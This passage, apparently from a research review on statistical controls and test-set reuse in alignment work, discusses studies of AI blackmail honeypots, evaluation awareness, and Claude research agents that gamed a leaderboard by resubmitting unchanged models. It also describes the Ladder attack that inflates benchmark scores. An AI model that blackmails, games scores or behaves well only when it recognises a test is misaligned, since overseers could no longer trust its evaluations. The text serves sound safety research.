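The researchers conclude that, in at least some setups, part of the benefit of inoculation prompting comes from the mismatch between training and test prompts, though they cannot say how much. They still think that when inoculation prompting works well, it does so mainly for the reason its inventors gave. The persuasion setup fits that view, since the inoculation prompts reduced toxicity more, on average, than the irrelevant ones.

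They used only one random seed for each data point, so any single comparison is limited evidence. With bad medical advice, for example, a prompt about being a chess player reduced misalignment for reasons they could not explain. A lucky seed is one possible explanation, as in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment. The overall pattern is more credible than any one of these results because it recurs in several setups, though not in the Spanish one.

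### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, can run an especially strict control by applying their methods to a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so it contains no learned mechanism for the methods to find.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain areas that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately run thousands of tests without correcting for how many they ran. The paper lists similar results in AI. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined a network's answer, can still look plausible after researchers scramble the network's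 weights. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into simpler features, find features that seem meaningful even in language models with random weights.

The paper's own experiments use probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. If a probe can tell positive film reviews from negative ones, it is tempting to say that the network has learned to represent sentiment. To test this, the experimenters trained the same kind of probe on *B* = 100 random versions of the network and calculated

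$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B+1}$$

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01.

For the language model BERT, probes on every layer predicted the sentiment of reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on random networks. A third experiment tested whether the model Pythia encodes the locations of places. A probe could predict latitude and longitude fairly well from the vectors that represent the place names before any layer had processed them (R² of about 0.45, where 1 is perfect). Passing those vectors through random layers lowered this to about 0.38, while the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. The comparison with random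 networks therefore greatly weakened the claim about sentiment but did not overturn the one about geography.

Random networks do so well because much of the information is in the words themselves. "Terrible" and "wonderful" enter the network as different vectors, and random layers preserve some of that difference. A probe can therefore find sentiment in BERT even if BERT has computed nothing about it. This makes the probe's success weak evidence that BERT has learned about sentiment, though it may still have done so.

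*Dead Salmons* argues that many proposed fixes for these faults, such as limiting how complex a probe can be, are themselves statistical controls that researchers have introduced one at a time. This is its response to the objection that the faults belong to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. It agrees with the aim of judging explanations by their usefulness, but notes that a usefulness score also needs a comparison with random networks. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

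A harder problem is that an explanation can pass the random-network test while a rival fits the same evidence. In the paper's smallest example, an input *X* is 0 or 1, two components *A* and *B* each copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Someone who thinks *A* produces the output can switch off *B* and see that the output stays correct, but someone who favours *B* can switch off *A* and see the same thing. To separate the explanations, a researcher has to force *A* to 1 while the input is 0. The output becomes 1, which rules out the explanation that ignores *A*. Forcing *B* to 1 instead rules out the explanation that ignores *B*. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate rival explanations.

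### Swapping in an inert ingredient

The experiments with noise added to batch normalization, the fact about Venus and the random weights all use versions of the same test. The researcher replaces the ingredient that supposedly causes the effect with something inert, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the effect remains. If it does, the explanation is wrong or incomplete, even if the method works.

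For the blackmail team, this means the comparison with gardening documents suggested earlier, with the two sets matched in length, tone and quality. Suppose the true blackmail rates are 15% with no added documents, 12% with gardening and 10% with honesty. The part of the fall that depends on honesty is then

$$\frac{12-10}{15-10}=40\%$$

Detecting the 2-point difference between honesty and gardening would take more than 75 training runs of each kind, by the same rule of thumb that gave 12 for a 5-point fall. A team that can do only a few runs can still learn something if honesty has a large effect and gardening has none. Similar results from so few runs would not show that the two effects are equal.

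Testing a single seemingly irrelevant control is not enough, because it may have an effect of its own. In the Spanish setup, the irrelevant prompts strengthened the traits, and the chess player prompt had an effect that other irrelevant prompts did not. The team could use documents about gardening, railways and cookery so that its conclusion doesn't depend on an oddity of one subject. The explanations developers offer for training on documents and stories need the same kind of comparison.

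The test can also reject an ingredient that works. Suppose that honesty and calm prose are each enough to reduce blackmail, like the two components in the small example. Calm gardening documents would then do as well as calm honesty documents, and the team would wrongly conclude that honesty does nothing. To detect this, the team would have to train models on both calm and agitated documents about each subject. If blackmail stays high only with the agitated gardening documents, either ingredient is enough.

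## How a held-out test set loses its value with reuse

The blackmail team has scored every mix on the same 200 scenarios and used each score to decide what to train next. A test set gives a fair estimate of how a model will do on new cases only if the model does not depend on it. The team's later models depend on these scenarios, even though no scenario appeared in the training data. With a slightly different 200 scenarios, the fourth mix might have scored worse than the third, and the team would have built the fifth mix around something else.

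Suppose a researcher fixes *k* models before looking at a test set of *n* independent examples. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the chance that any of the *k* measured error rates is more than *ε* from the true one:

$$P(\text{any error}>\varepsilon)\le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

With 400 models and 4,000 examples, there is at least a 95% chance that all the measured rates are within 3.5 percentage points of the true rates. The margin grows slowly as more models are tried, with the square root of ln *k* for *k* models. But as Arora and Zhang (2021) note in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, researchers in practice see how earlier models did on the test set before they design the next one, a case the inequality does not cover.

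*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows how much reuse can inflate a test score. Someone who knows nothing about a set of yes/no questions submits many lists of random answers, keeps the lists that score at least 50%, and submits the majority vote of those lists. Each kept list tends to be slightly lucky on these questions, and the vote combines those small advantages. With 4,000 questions and 400 random lists, the best single list should score about 52.3%, and the majority vote about 57%. On new questions the vote would score 50%, so its test score is about 7 percentage points too high, because the attacker used the lists' scores to build it.

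### Three sources of false gains

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a search like the team's can produce false gains.

| Source | How it could happen to the blackmail team | Would new scenarios every round prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Within-round selection | The team trains eight mixes at once and keeps the one with the lowest score | No |
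| Repeated testing | The team tests a new mix every week until a useless one passes | No |
| Adaptive dependence | The team sees which scenarios still produce blackmail and writes its next documents to suit them | Yes |

Selection alone produces the lead calculated earlier for the best of many noisy runs. A Bonferroni correction can account for selection and repeated testing by counting the tests, but it cannot account for adaptive dependence. Adaptive dependence is the problem of forking paths spread over many rounds, so the tests the team would have run after different scores also matter.

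Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) began the formal study of this problem in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. The standard remedy is to use new data for every question that depends on earlier answers, but dividing 200 scenarios among 20 rounds leaves only ten for each. Dwork and colleagues proved that a researcher can ask far more questions of the same data if the answers contain a little random noise. The idea comes from differential privacy. An answer that reveals little about any one example also reveals little about the peculiarities of the sample, so the researcher cannot fit the next question to them.

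### The reusable holdout

The same group turned this into a practical algorithm, Thresholdout, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). A researcher may study the training set freely but can reach the holdout set (the test data) only through the algorithm. Thresholdout starts with a threshold, such as 4 points, and a budget. Whenever the researcher asks for an average, such as a model's accuracy, it does the following:

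1. If the budget has run out, it gives no answer.
2. Otherwise, it computes the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
3. If the two differ by less than the threshold plus some random noise, it returns the training average.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average plus random noise, reduces the budget by one, and draws new noise for the threshold.

If a model is right on 70% of the training set and 69% of the holdout set, the researcher will probably see 70%, and learns only that the two figures are close. If the holdout figure is 60%, the researcher will probably see a figure near 60%, and this uses up one unit of the budget. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of times the researcher overfits grows more slowly than the square of that size.

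Dwork and colleagues tested the algorithm on pure noise. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin toss. Their simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, by at least one standard deviation, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier by majority vote. The classifier was more than 63% accurate on the holdout set, though no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

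Readers can check the 63% by hand. About 500 of the 10,000 attributes should pass the filter by luck, with an average holdout correlation of about 0.015. Together they shift the total vote by about 7.6 toward the right answer, against a standard deviation of about 22. A shift of 0.34 standard deviations gives the right answer 63% of the time.

When the analyst had to use Thresholdout instead, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true accuracy. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes did carry some information about the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier. So Thresholdout prevented false discoveries without blocking real ones, at least on data this simple.

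The experiment used less noise than the proof requires. With its stated constants, the theorem would require about nine million examples to answer 20 questions to within 5 points with 95% confidence and a budget of two. Dwork and colleagues say these constants are not meant for direct use, so a team with 200 scenarios has no usable guarantee.

### Revealing only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is simpler. It stores the best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by a set margin, the Ladder releases the new score, rounded. Otherwise it repeats the previous score. The random lists in the attack would mostly get the same reply, so the attacker could not tell which were lucky. Each new score released must beat the last by at least the margin, so the Ladder can release only a limited number of them, and the whole exchange reveals little about the test set.

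In the version that needs no tuning, the margin is one standard error of the paired difference between the two submissions. Blum and Hardt applied this version to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle machine learning competition and got almost the same ranking as the official one. They also suggest a possible reason why reuse is sometimes harmless. People who use a test set only to check whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder.

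Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, propose revealing even less about the held-out data. A researcher explores one part of the data freely and learns only whether each hypothesis passes or fails on the rest, with no score or *p*-value. The researcher can then test and reject exponentially many false hypotheses, provided the search stops after a few have passed.

### REUSE

Sun and colleagues apply similar restrictions to AI agents that improve themselves. In each round, an agent proposes *K* modified versions of the current system. Their method, REUSE, compares each version with the current system on a fixed evaluation set and returns to the agent only which version, if any, was promoted.

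The comparison is a paired sign test. REUSE counts the tasks on which exactly one of the two systems succeeds. If the new version is no better, it should win at most half of these on average, so the *p*-value is the probability of getting at least that many heads from the same number of fair coin tosses. How small the *p*-value has to be depends on the error budget for each candidate in round *t* after *p* promotions:

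$$\delta_{t,p}=\alpha\times w_t\times v_p\times\frac{1}{K}\times\frac{1}{\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p}},\qquad w_t=\frac{1}{t(t+1)},\quad v_p=\frac{1}{(p+1)(p+2)}$$

Here *α* is the acceptable probability of any false promotion in the whole run. The weights *w* and *v* each add up to 1, and they divide *α* among the rounds and the possible numbers of promotions. One factor of *K* accounts for the choice among candidates within a round.

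The remaining factor corrects for adaptive dependence. The *p* earlier promotions can have fallen in C(*t*−1, *p*) sets of rounds, with *K* possible winners each time, which makes C(*t*−1, *p*) × *K*<sup>*p*</sup> possible histories. The agent's only information about the evaluation set is this history. If one history were fixed in advance, the agent's next candidates would not depend on the evaluation set, and an ordinary test of them would be valid. REUSE makes the test strict enough to cover all possible histories at once, so it is valid for whichever one occurs.

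Half of each budget goes to the sign test and half to a lower bound on total progress. If the two systems disagree on a share *d* of tasks, the smallest true gain that REUSE can reliably detect with *n* tasks is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d\,\ln(2/\delta_{t,p})}{n}}$$

With *α* = 0.05, eight candidates per round, 2,000 tasks and 10% disagreement, the figures are:

| | Round 1, no promotions | Round 20, three promotions |
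|---|---|---|
| *w<sub>t</sub>* | 1/2 | 1/420 |
| *v<sub>p</sub>* | 1/2 | 1/20 |
| Possible histories | 1 | 969 × 8³ = 496,128 |
| Error budget per candidate | 0.0016 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² |
| Detectable gain | 2.7 points | 5.3 points |

The budget shrinks by a factor of a billion, but the smallest detectable gain only doubles, because it depends on the square root of a logarithm. But improvements usually get smaller as a search goes on, while REUSE requires larger ones. Sun and colleagues show that some growth in the required improvement is unavoidable for a broad class of threshold rules.

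The honesty mix would not have passed. Suppose the old and new models behave differently in 20 of the 200 scenarios, and the new one is better in 15 of these, so blackmail falls from 30 cases to 20. The sign test gives *p* = 0.021. With one candidate per round and no earlier promotions, REUSE would require a *p*-value of about 0.0006 or lower in round four, so the new model would have to be better in at least 18 of the 20. The guarantee would not apply anyway, because the team has already seen the scores and read the transcripts.

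Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on land-cover classification, not on alignment. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that predicted whether a plot of land had a particular type of cover. Each run lasted 200 rounds, and they repeated it with 30 seeds for each size of evaluation set. They judged whether promotions were real improvements on 50,000 separate examples. These are some of the results with 2,000 evaluation examples:

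| Promotion rule | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | True gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate, if better than the current system | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| "Elite" population search | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 points |
| Ordinary 5% test of each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points |
| Bonferroni correction | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

REUSE reduced the share of false promotions to zero, from as much as 20.7% in the population search. But an ordinary significance test also removed most of them, and the Bonferroni correction, which ignores adaptive dependence, removed them all. The experiment is therefore good evidence for testing candidates before promoting them, but it does not show that adaptive dependence did any harm in this task.

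It is also unclear why REUSE made so much more progress than the Bonferroni correction. With eight candidates tested per round, REUSE's formula is stricter than Bonferroni's after the first promotion, so the thresholds do not explain the difference. With 10,000 evaluation examples, the difference nearly disappeared (7.19 points against 6.90).

Picking the best candidate without any test led to about the same final accuracy as REUSE. The 75 false promotions were almost harmless if the goal is only a better classifier, but they would matter to someone who read the promotion log as a list of changes that work, as the blackmail team does with its own log.

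### Benchmarks that survived years of reuse

In 2015 Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle competitions as clear evidence that people overfit to test sets they reuse. Kaggle shows contestants their scores on one part of the test data during a competition and decides the winner on another part, so researchers can measure the overfitting directly. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues did this for 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). They found little overfitting, typically under 1 percentage point of accuracy even among the best submissions.

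In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had been using for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet, but the models ranked in almost exactly the same order, and each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If the drop had come from overfitting to the old images, later gains should have shrunk on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

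More recent work on hyperparameters, which are training settings such as the learning rate, is also fairly reassuring. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), about 60% of tuning runs showed no overfitting to the validation data. For *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks and deliberately tuned on the test data. Scores rose on every benchmark, but the gains were usually small compared with other sources of noise. The ranking of models barely changed when all of them were tuned this way, though comparing a model tuned on the test set with one tuned on separate data was unfair.

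That study provides less evidence about the tuning loop than its title suggests. Fregonara and colleagues drew 30 random configurations for each model and kept the best. Earlier scores never influenced later configurations, so the study measured the effect of selection but not of adaptive dependence.

The Kaggle results cover people who adapted to their scores, but most of those competitions had thousands of test examples. Some of the exceptions that Roelofs and colleagues found had very small test sets, including one with 400 public examples and one with 209. Others had public and private data that differed systematically. The blackmail team's set of 200 scenarios is closer in size to those small test sets than to a typical competition's. A small test set also makes scores noisier even without overfitting, so reuse may not explain the whole gap in the competitions that had one.

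### Short recipes carry little information

Researchers have proposed several reasons why reuse has done so little damage. One is the Ladder-like behaviour that Blum and Hardt suggested. Another is that competing models make many of the same errors, which leaves less room for luck to separate them. A third is that overfitting is harder when each question has many possible answers. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested another explanation on AI research agents, which is that successful training strategies are short enough to describe in a few words and so cannot contain much information about a particular test set.

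In their experiment, one Claude agent, the explorer, repeatedly tried to improve a model and saw its validation score each time. A second agent summarised the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third, the reproducer, received only the summary and the training data. The experiment used eight datasets, with tasks that included classifying images, modelling language and predicting which chatbot responses people prefer. The reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. Without a summary, it only matched the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries contained useful information.

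Bertran and colleagues also ran explorers that were told only whether each model had beaten the previous best. These explorers did at least as well on held-out data as those that saw full scores. The exact scores seem to have helped little, so hiding them hurts performance less than one might expect.

If the explanation is right, a short summary of a strategy that exploits the validation data should not be enough to reproduce its result. To check this, the researchers gave explorers the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was over 10% better than the result on held-out data. Reproducers with 128-token summaries failed to match any of these 38 results, and failed to match 6 of the other 64.

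This is a good test for blatant overfitting, such as training on the validation examples. It is less clear how well the test would detect the milder overfitting that builds up through scores alone, since the ordinary explorers showed none. The mathematical guarantee is also weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, a 32-token summary guarantees the reproducer's accuracy only to within about 20 points, so most of the support comes from the experiments.

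The blackmail team could use the same idea by giving its short recipe, "Add several thousand documents about honesty", to colleagues who had never seen the 200 scenarios. If the colleagues wrote their own documents and got the same fall over several seeds, the fall would not depend on details of those scenarios. If only the team's own documents worked, the team might have written them with the failed transcripts in mind, because even with a short recipe, the documents have room for thousands of hints about the test.

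### When there are many scores

Most of the reassuring evidence comes from benchmarks with one main score. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that the Ladder's protection can fail when a benchmark reports several scores. With one score, few submissions set a new record, so the leaderboard reveals little about the test set. With ten scores, a submission can be the best under one weighting and mediocre under the rest, which means that many more submissions reveal new information about the test set.

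For a fixed number of criteria, the test set provably has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, *k*. If the number of criteria grows in proportion to log *k*, the test set has to grow with √*k*. Both results assume the worst case, in which a developer exploits the feedback as effectively as possible.

They also attacked saved results from four language model benchmarks. Their attacker submitted thousands of "routers", each of which randomly assigned every prompt to one of two language models, and then combined the routers by majority vote, much as in Blum and Hardt's attack. In one version, the leaderboard released an overall score only if it set a new record. In the other, it released a router's score on each task unless an earlier router had scored at least as high on every task.

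| Average over four benchmarks | Overall records only | Task-by-task scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between reused and held-out scores (90th percentile) | 4.14 points | 8.36 points |
| Attacker came first on the reused data but not on the held-out data | 49% of trials | 95% of trials |

The attacks took 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, and no ordinary developer works this way. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in normal development. But safety teams tend to look at many scores at once, and the blackmail team also reads transcripts, which contain far more information than any leaderboard. The team could read the transcripts from half of its scenarios and learn only whether each new model passes or fails on the other half. However, measuring a 15% blackmail rate on 100 scenarios instead of 200 would raise its standard error from 2.5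 percentage points to 3.6.

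## Held-out evaluations in alignment training

A team can limit what it learns from a test set, and it can also test its model on situations unlike those in the training data. Kutasov and colleagues trained models at Anthropic on data that resembled their test and on data that did not, and the two kinds of data had different effects.

The three honeypot evals cover blackmail, sabotaging research and framing a person for a crime. Claude generated scenarios resembling these evals, and training on transcripts from them lowered Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of such behavior from 22% to 15%, and then to about 3%. A larger set of these transcripts and a much smaller set of examples of advice to users lowered the rate further.

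| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None of these (Claude Sonnet 4 as it was) | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the assistant declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasons in the responses | 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The 15% is surprisingly high, since every transcript in that dataset showed an assistant resisting a temptation very like the ones in the test.

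In the advice dataset, the user faces a dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. The assistant only gives advice in an ordinary chat, whereas in the honeypots the model uses tools and acts on its own. The advice dataset still matched the result of the largest honeypot dataset with 1/28 of the tokens.

A broader automated audit separated the two approaches. Training on honeypot-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour there, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score of the models compared. Kutasov and colleagues call training against the test risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. They see the same pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did train on the synthetic honeypots, hardly ever blackmails in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaves far more often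 than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not. (That comparison is weaker evidence, since the two models differ in many other ways.)

### Held out of training, used for choosing

No transcript in the advice training resembled the honeypots, but the researchers still used the honeypots to make decisions. Kutasov and colleagues describe their usual process as iterating on solutions that generalise to a held-out eval, and they compared many datasets on the same three honeypots. An eval used this way is a validation set, even if it doesn't resemble the training data.

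Selection probably did not produce the main result. The researchers list eight sets of extra instructions for generating responses, and the 3% comes from the best of them. If all eight were useless, with a true rate of 15%, and the scores were as noisy as the blackmail team's, including variation between seeds, the best of the eight would average about 8%, still well above 3%. Smaller differences are less certain. When the researchers left out a step that improved the prompts in the advice dataset, the rate rose from about 1% to 2%, which they treat as within the error bars.

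Some of the selection happened before any training. The researchers were looking for data that differed from the honeypots but would still improve the honeypot score, and the advice dataset was the best they developed. Such a search covers an unknown number of ideas, so nobody can correct for it as they would for 20 training runs. The audit is a more independent test, as long as nobody used its scores to choose a dataset.

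### Several explanations for the same gain

A gain on a held-out eval shows that an effect generalizes at least as far as that eval, but not what caused it. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour works better than only showing it good behaviour. The drop from 15% to 3% supports this fairly well, because the assistant declined in both datasets. The number of transcripts does not explain the drop, since the results were similar when they cut some of the datasets to exactly 8,000 transcripts each.

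But the extra instructions changed more than the amount of reasoning. The best set told the model to be open about uncertainty, to respect established rules, and to let humans make the final decision. A model trained on the resulting responses might have learned to defer to people rather than to reason about ethics, and either would reduce blackmail. To find out which it learned, the researchers could test scenarios in which the person in charge asks for something unethical. A model that reasons well should refuse, while one that has mostly learned deference should be more likely to comply.

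The advice dataset raises a similar question. Misbehaviour rose to 19%, not far below the original model's 22%, when Claude no longer rewrote the dataset's responses to fit Anthropic's principles, known as its constitution. So the advice format did little without the rewriting. Rewriting could help by bringing in the constitution's principles, or by making the responses clearer or more thorough. An inert-ingredient control would have Claude rewrite the responses for clarity without showing it the constitution.

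Kutasov and colleagues also ask why Claude 4 models blackmailed. They consider three explanations: the alignment training rewarded the wrong behaviour, some other part of training had a bad side effect, or the safety training had gaps. They favour the third. At the time, nearly all the safety training consisted of chats without tools, and in an unfamiliar situation the model might fall back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

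One result fits this account especially well. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The safety training had been about Claude, so it would have less effect on a model that was acting as another character.

Other parts of the argument are weaker. Better safety data reduces blackmail, but this does not show that poor safety data caused it, just as aspirin relieving a headache does not show that a lack of aspirin caused the headache. The researchers also note that alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. However, those experiments used environments aimed at harmlessness. They are evidence against the first explanation but much weaker evidence against the second, because a bad side effect could come from training on coding or other skills.

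The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. With a large dataset, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. They say they don't fully understand why documents work better than the same content in chat form, and that such gaps limit how well they can predict the methods' behaviour in new settings. Among their experimental models, those that knew the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and blackmailed less. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had "somewhat" internalised the principles rather than just memorised them.

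### A stress test with two motives

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examines when alignment midtraining fails. This method continues a model's pretraining on documents about how an AI should behave, before the model learns to hold conversations. To avoid interference from what models already know, the researchers invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk's charter sets out which crew should get each voyage, based on qualifications and whose turn it is, and never mentions cost. A clerk that wanted to maximise profit would choose the cheapest crew.

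The main experiment had four steps:

1. Train a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter.
2. Teach it to follow ordinary instructions.
3. Fine-tune it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice is also the cheapest, so that either motive gives the right answer.
4. Test it on assignments in which the two motives lead to different choices.

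The model followed the charter in 90% of the test cases. A second model, trained on documents about profit-seeking clerks, chose the cheapest crew in 92%. The documents therefore determined which motive each model learned from ambiguous examples.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with examples that favoured the opposite motive. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13%, and profit-seeking in the second model fell from 92% to 46%. The conflicting examples totalled only 45,000 or 80,000 tokens (the paper gives both figures).

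The 2% matters more than its size suggests, because those were the only fine-tuning examples that could distinguish the two motives, and they all favoured the wrong one. The other 8,028 fit both motives equally well. A developer whose fine-tuning data contain thousands of clear examples of good behaviour is in a better position, though both motives weakened when the researchers used 10% charter examples, 10% profit examples and 80% ambiguous ones.

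Routine chat tests did not reveal the change. The model that followed the charter 90% of the time and the one that followed it 13% of the time knew its clauses about equally well and were about equally likely to say they preferred rules to profit. This suggests that what a model can recite or endorse is weaker evidence of what it will do. Kutasov and colleagues have better evidence than recitation alone because they also measured blackmail, but their correlation came from models that had not been given conflicting examples.

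Midtraining also carried over only partly to rules that the fine-tuning left out. The documents covered seven clauses of the charter, but the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of them. Midtraining on the documents raised the large model's performance on the other two from 19% to 53%, and a 27-billion-parameter model's from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' demonstrations of those two clauses with general descriptions.

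In a further experiment, the researchers taught models "Python 4", an invented programming language with eight unusual rules, and fine-tuned the models on examples of four of those rules. As fine-tuning continued, the models became less likely to follow the other four.

In one model, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points with ordinary fine-tuning, but by only 8 points with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheaper crew. Anthropic, by contrast, found that the benefits of constitutional documents survive reinforcement learning. The two results could both be correct, because Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, while the reward in the invented world was compatible with either motive.

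Baines and colleagues do not directly refute Anthropic's explanation, because they used their own setting and publicly known methods, and they expect leading developers to have better methods. An arbitrary charter may also be easier to displace than honesty, which appears in a great many training texts. They ran most conditions with only one seed. The main effect is too large and appears in too many models to be explained by variation between seeds, but the sizes of the smaller effects are uncertain.

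The most informative next experiment would apply the same stress test to Anthropic's own pipeline. Researchers could train models with and without the constitutional documents, add a few examples in which the assistant breaks a rule to reach its goal, and then compare blackmail rates. If the documents have given the model a lasting motive, the examples should lead to less blackmail in models trained with the documents.

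### Automated researchers and a hidden benchmark

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) separate choosing from testing more clearly in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave AI agents ten alignment failures to fix in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one processor, saw the score and tried again.

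The agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once. On each benchmark, a method's score was the share of the gap to perfect performance that it closed, so going from 60% to 80% would count as one half. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method scored zero overall if there was even one benchmark it did not improve. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly harmed performance in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following.

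For each of the ten failures, the method that topped the agents' leaderboard beat the untrained model on another benchmark that was hidden from the agents. If the methods were useless and each comparison was like a coin toss, the probability of winning all ten would be about 1 in 1,000.

The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, which they note made it a validation set for that choice. Their final test was Petri, an automated audit in which a language model holds adversarial conversations with the trained model. They did not use its results to select anything. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure at one, three and five turns of conversation. This is good evidence that the improvements extend beyond the benchmarks the agents optimised.

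The comparison with human researchers is less secure. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. As Chen and colleagues point out, the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result was the best of about 150. If every method were equally good and every score equally noisy, the best of 150 would score about 2.6 standard errors above the average, while the best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, would score about 1.0 above it.

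Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method and motivation. The system froze the paper before any results came in, so the agent could not make up a new rationale afterwards. But freezing a rationale does not test it, because with 150 frozen papers for one failure, one of them has to belong to the winner, and the winning method may have worked for a reason other than the one in its paper.

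The agents still tried to get better scores by chance. After each run, a monitor searched the records of all 1,601 methods and flagged 39 for cheating. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a better score. One agent called it "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Rerunning a model is good practice when the results are averaged, but the leaderboard rewarded the highest score. One lucky rerun reached the top three, though none of the 39 became a final reported method. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

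In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 training datasets in about 60 hours and raised the Petri alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This time the agent was optimising the Petri score, so Petri was no longer a held-out test. To guard against one way of gaming the score, the researchers rejected any dataset that made the model more aware of being evaluated.

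### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It can make even an eval that nobody has used before a poor guide to ordinary behaviour. Let *a* be the share of test scenarios in which a model recognises the test and acts on it. Let *m*<sub>1</sub> be its rate of misbehaviour in those scenarios and *m*<sub>2</sub> its rate in the rest. Then

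$$\text{measured rate}=a\,m_1+(1-a)\,m_2$$

Suppose the blackmail team's old model never blackmails in scenarios it recognises as tests and blackmails in 20% of the others. If it recognises a quarter of the scenarios as tests, its measured rate is 15%. If the only effect of the honesty documents is to raise that share to half, the rate falls to 10%. The team would see the same drop with new seeds and with new scenarios of the same kind, although the model is no less likely to blackmail when it thinks the situation is real.

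Recent models seem to respond to signs of a test. In the blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one honeypot task stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but the design is good because only the added line differed between the two versions of the task.

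The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of another model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and reported that it considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a blog post, discusses a stricter measure from Anthropic's own report on the model. Investigators looked at the model's internal activity, and a judge decided whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

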